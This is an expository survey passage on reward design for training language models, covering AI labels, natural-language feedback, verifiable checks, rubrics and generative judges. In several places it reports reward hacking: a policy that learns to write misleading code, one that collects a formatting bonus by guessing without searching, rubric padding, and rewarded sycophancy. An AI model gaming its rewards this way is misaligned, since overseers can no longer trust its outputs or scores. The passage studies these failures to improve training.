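The smallest change is to keep the reward model but replace the human labellers with language models. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* so that researchers could study RLHF without hiring labellers. Models such as GPT-4 read an instruction and two responses and pick the better one. Their labels agreed well with people's choices and cost about 45 times less than crowd workers' labels.

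Researchers found that a single GPT-4 prompt gave labels that were too consistent to imitate those of a group of people, so they mixed several models and prompts and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. Their experiments reproduced the overoptimisation they saw with human labels only when they added this variation. Consistent labels may therefore postpone overoptimisation, but they can also be consistently wrong, and an evaluation that uses the same language model will not reveal this.

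Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains on preference labels from a language model. In Lee and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries, it produced policies that people liked about as much as those trained on human labels. The AI labels are only cheaper. Each one still records just which response was preferred, and the reward model learns the labelling model's tastes as well as its good judgment. RLAIF is therefore safest on tasks that language models already judge well, which may not include checking summaries for accuracy.

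### Feedback in words

A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information, and a ranking of nine conveys at most about 18 bits. A person writing a comment can explain exactly what to change.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used such comments in *Training Language Models with Natural Language Feedback*. GPT-3 wrote a summary, a person commented on it, and GPT-3 used the comment to write several new versions. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version most similar in meaning to the comment. They reached roughly human-level summarisation with only 100 comments, whereas the 2020 study had used 64,832 comparisons. The two studies started from different models, so the ratio exaggerates the advantage. The method also needs a model that can act on a comment, and only the largest model they tested, with 175 billion parameters, did so accurately.

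Writing comments takes longer than making comparisons. The procedure also produces a better policy but no way to score new text, so it can't supply the hundreds of thousands of rewards that reinforcement learning needs. Researchers have since also used comments to train generative reward models.

### Automatic checks

A program can score some tasks without any human judgment, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards of this kind to train R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without any supervised fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the only rewards were for correct answers and for putting the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it avoided neural reward models at this stage because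 the policy may learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

A check is easy to run, and its meaning does not change as the policy improves. If the check captures the whole task, a policy that passes more often is solving more problems. Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for writing programs that passed two simple tests, but the tests did not capture the whole task, and the policy learned to write code that misled people.

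Small additions to a check can also create loopholes. While training the Rufus-Air model to search the web, Chang and colleagues at Amazon gave a bonus for putting the final answer in a box. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and required at least two successful uses of a tool before giving any positive reward. They acknowledge that a policy could still search, ignore the results and answer from memory.

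Pass-or-fail rewards often provide no training signal. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so if they all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero. When Chang and colleagues ran eight attempts at each search question, 31.4% of the questions were answered correctly every time and 15.5% never were, so nearly half were useless for training at that point. A numeric reward model almost always gives different scores to different responses, but some of those differences are noise.

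Rewards in the search stage were also noisy, because the language model that compared each answer with the known one gave partial credit and was not always consistent. Standard GRPO amplifies such noise because it divides by the spread of the scores. In a paired experiment, the run without this division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, while the standard version scored between 49.7 and 58.7.

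### Rubrics

Checks are cheaper and less subjective than rubrics, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), but rubrics are more useful for partial credit, safety and the quality of explanations. A rubric lists criteria for a good response, and a language model scores the response on each. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, combines the scores as

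$$R(y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight.

Suppose the rubric for a question about a medicine gives a weight of 3 to stating the correct dose, 1 to mentioning side effects and 1 to staying under 200 words. A response that only gets the dose right earns 3/5, or 0.6. One that meets only the other two criteria earns 0.4. With equal weights, the second response would score higher, 0.67 to 0.33, so the ranking depends on the weights as well as the criteria.

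For instruction following, Chang and colleagues used a stricter rule that gives a positive reward only if the response meets every criterion. A program checks the mechanical criteria, such as the number of paragraphs, and a language model checks the rest, such as whether the response respects a preference the user mentioned several turns earlier. After this stage, the model's score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, and from 31.1 to 55.8 on a test of long conversations.

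The team's rubric included only things a response must do. When they added desirable but optional criteria, about ten per prompt, the policy began to write long, redundant answers that tried to cover as many criteria as possible. With only the necessary criteria, responses became shorter during training. A rubric can therefore produce a length bias, though this bias is easier to trace than one in a numeric reward model.

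Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a rubric to make the whole reward adjustable. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored responses on each criterion and also ranked them using the constitution. The researchers then found the criterion weights that best predicted the rankings. A developer can read and change each weight because it applies to a named criterion, whereas the last layer of an ordinary reward model calculates a weighted sum of thousands of unlabelled hidden numbers.

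Some criteria can't be scored from a single response. To score sycophancy, the method removes the user's opinion from the prompt, generates new responses and checks whether the substance changes. The researchers found that their fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When they penalised it, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training. In another experiment, they trained reward models on labels with a deliberate gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric reproduced much less.

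Adjustable weights don't remove conflicts between aims. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The experiments used gentle optimisation, fine-tuning a model on the highest-scoring of several candidate responses. Reinforcement learning would give a policy more opportunity to exploit the scoring, and Gaebler and colleagues note that earlier rubrics had proved exploitable. A rubric reward also depends heavily on the language model that applies it, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, and scoring 89 criteria takes far more computation than running a numeric reward model once.

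### From a verdict to a number

A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, sometimes after reasoning, so it can draw on the language model's knowledge and follow instructions about what to look for. Methods like DPO can use its verdicts directly because they require only a label for which response is better, while PPO and GRPO require a number for each response.

The usual way to get a reward from a judge is to have it compare each response with a reference response and use the probability that it prefers the response as the reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that this is why good rankers can be poor scorers. Suppose the reference is mediocre and the policy writes one decent answer and one excellent one. After reasoning, the judge may be almost certain that each beats the reference. Both then get a reward of 0.99, so training doesn't favour the excellent one.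 The probability measures the judge's confidence in its verdict, which can be high even when the difference in quality is small.

Their alternative is to count wins:

$$r(o_i)=\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,o_i \text{ beats } o_j\,]$$

where the o's are the policy's responses to one prompt and α is a scaling factor. A second version counts wins against a fixed set of responses from a reference model, which does not change as the policy improves. The table shows results with reward models of 8 billion parameters and a policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test open-ended chat, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

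| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Numeric reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability of preference | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins against the policy's other responses | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against fixed responses | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| The same, with a majority vote of eight verdicts | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

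The generative model was hardly better than the numeric one when the probability was used as the reward, but counting wins instead gave a clear improvement on all three tests. The comparison slightly favours the generative models, because their training data included people's written reasons, while the numeric model learned only which response won. The main experiment also did not convert the numeric model's scores into wins, which might have improved that model's results too.

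The improvement is expensive. With eight fixed responses and eight verdicts on each pair, scoring a single response takes 64 written judgments.

### Accuracy and consistency

Generative reward models are not clearly more accurate than numeric ones. Zhou and Li compared two models on RMGAP, the test in which each prompt calls for a particular style. One was a numeric Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, and the other was a general-purpose Qwen3 model, about 30 times larger, that was prompted to rank the responses. Zhou and Li also reworded every prompt twice and counted how often the ranking of the four responses stayed exactly the same.

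| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 70.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | 58.1% | 40.0% |

The consistency test is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure. Even so, the gap between 58% and 16% is large, and a larger model did not solve the problem. Majority votes like those in the win-count experiments can average out some of this instability, but they require more computation. Zhou and Li did not train policies, so they did not measure how much the inconsistency would affect training.

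Training a language model specifically as a judge helps. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one to list the differences between two responses, separate the important ones from those of style, write a rubric for that pair and then give a verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 67.7% for ArmoRM, the best of the older numeric models they tested. On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored higher, with 90.4% to their judge's 86.1%. They did not test Skywork-Reward-V2, one version of which has scored far higher on RM-Bench.

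### Does reasoning make a better reward?

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues tested whether judges that reason also train better policies. They trained judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, some to give only a verdict and others to reason first. Policies then wrote new pairs of stories throughout training and learned from the judges' choices through DPO. At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of comparisons. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. Its rating also fell less by the end of training, by an average of 60 points compared with 130.

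More training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

This doesn't establish that reasoning itself is harmful. The training method also differed, since the verdict-only judges learned to imitate correct verdicts and the reasoning judges learned through reinforcement learning. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge from the same Qwen3 family, so it may have shared biases with the judges that did well.

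A small check with a different, larger Qwen3 model makes this more plausible. Based on the gold ratings, the best stories from the verdict-only runs should win about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in another. With the larger model as judge, they won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 42 of 80 overall. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line.

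Reasoning judges may have given poor results because their training rewarded correct verdicts even when the reasoning was wrong. *R-Align* measures how often judges reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In one of its examples, a user is upset about freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the kinder response, but its stated reason is that the response uses bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to add bullet points instead of being kinder.

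The researchers had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each comparison and check whether each judge's reasoning matched it. On one benchmark, two judges chose the right response 74.7% and 74.1% of the time, but when they were right, the first judge's reasoning was unsound in 59% of cases and the second's in 40%. The first judge's policy was the one that collapsed in training.

Across the judges tested, the share of comparisons with both the right verdict and a sound reason correlated with the average performance of the trained policies at between 0.92 and 0.96. The share with the right verdict, regardless of the reason given, correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. The study compared only a handful of judges, several of them produced by the researchers' own method, so the exact figures are uncertain. Gemini-3-Pro gave by far the fewest unsound reasons as a judge, which is unsurprising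 because it had also written the reference explanations and marked the results.

The training experiment is better evidence. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy slightly but increased its share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reason were right reduced that share to 29.2%. On eight benchmarks, the policy averaged 53.9 before training, 59.1 after training with the original judge, 59.4 with the judge rewarded for verdicts alone, and 61.7 with the judge rewarded for both. Rewarding correct verdicts alone therefore improved the policy's average by only 0.3 points over the original judge.

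### What developers use

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that numeric reward models now have a smaller role, and that at least one major developer has dropped them.

| Model | Automatic checks | Language model as judge | Numeric reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Reasoning tasks | None | Helpfulness and safety, in the last stage |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Tasks that are easy to verify | Tasks that are hard to verify, with rubrics | None |
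| Rufus-Air, September 2026 | Mathematics, code and tool use | Instruction following and web search | Open-ended quality, in the last stage |

DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement learning stage used only rule-based rewards, and its second added models of human preference for helpfulness and safety. By the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had replaced numeric reward models with a generative one that judges responses against rubrics. The policy acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. But if the policy can't recognise a mistake when writing, it may also miss it when judging.

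Other developers, including those of the Norwegian summariser and the architectural model, have kept the numeric score, while the Mellum2 team relied on checks alone. Most of this evidence comes from developers who release their models openly, so it may not represent the whole industry.

Rufus-Air explains most clearly what a numeric reward model is still useful for. Chang and colleagues downloaded an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model instead of training their own or collecting new labels. They used it to make responses concise, helpful and harmless, because no check or rubric in the earlier stages had covered overall quality.

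They also found that it could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints, which made it unsuitable for instruction following and tool use. When they tried the more varied and difficult prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They settled on 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's older collection of conversations and stopped after 29 iterations.

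Results on the other benchmarks the team tracked during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points. Creative writing improved the most, but it remained the only area where Rufus-Air did worse than GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer trained from the same base. The team has not yet tried a reward model tuned for style.
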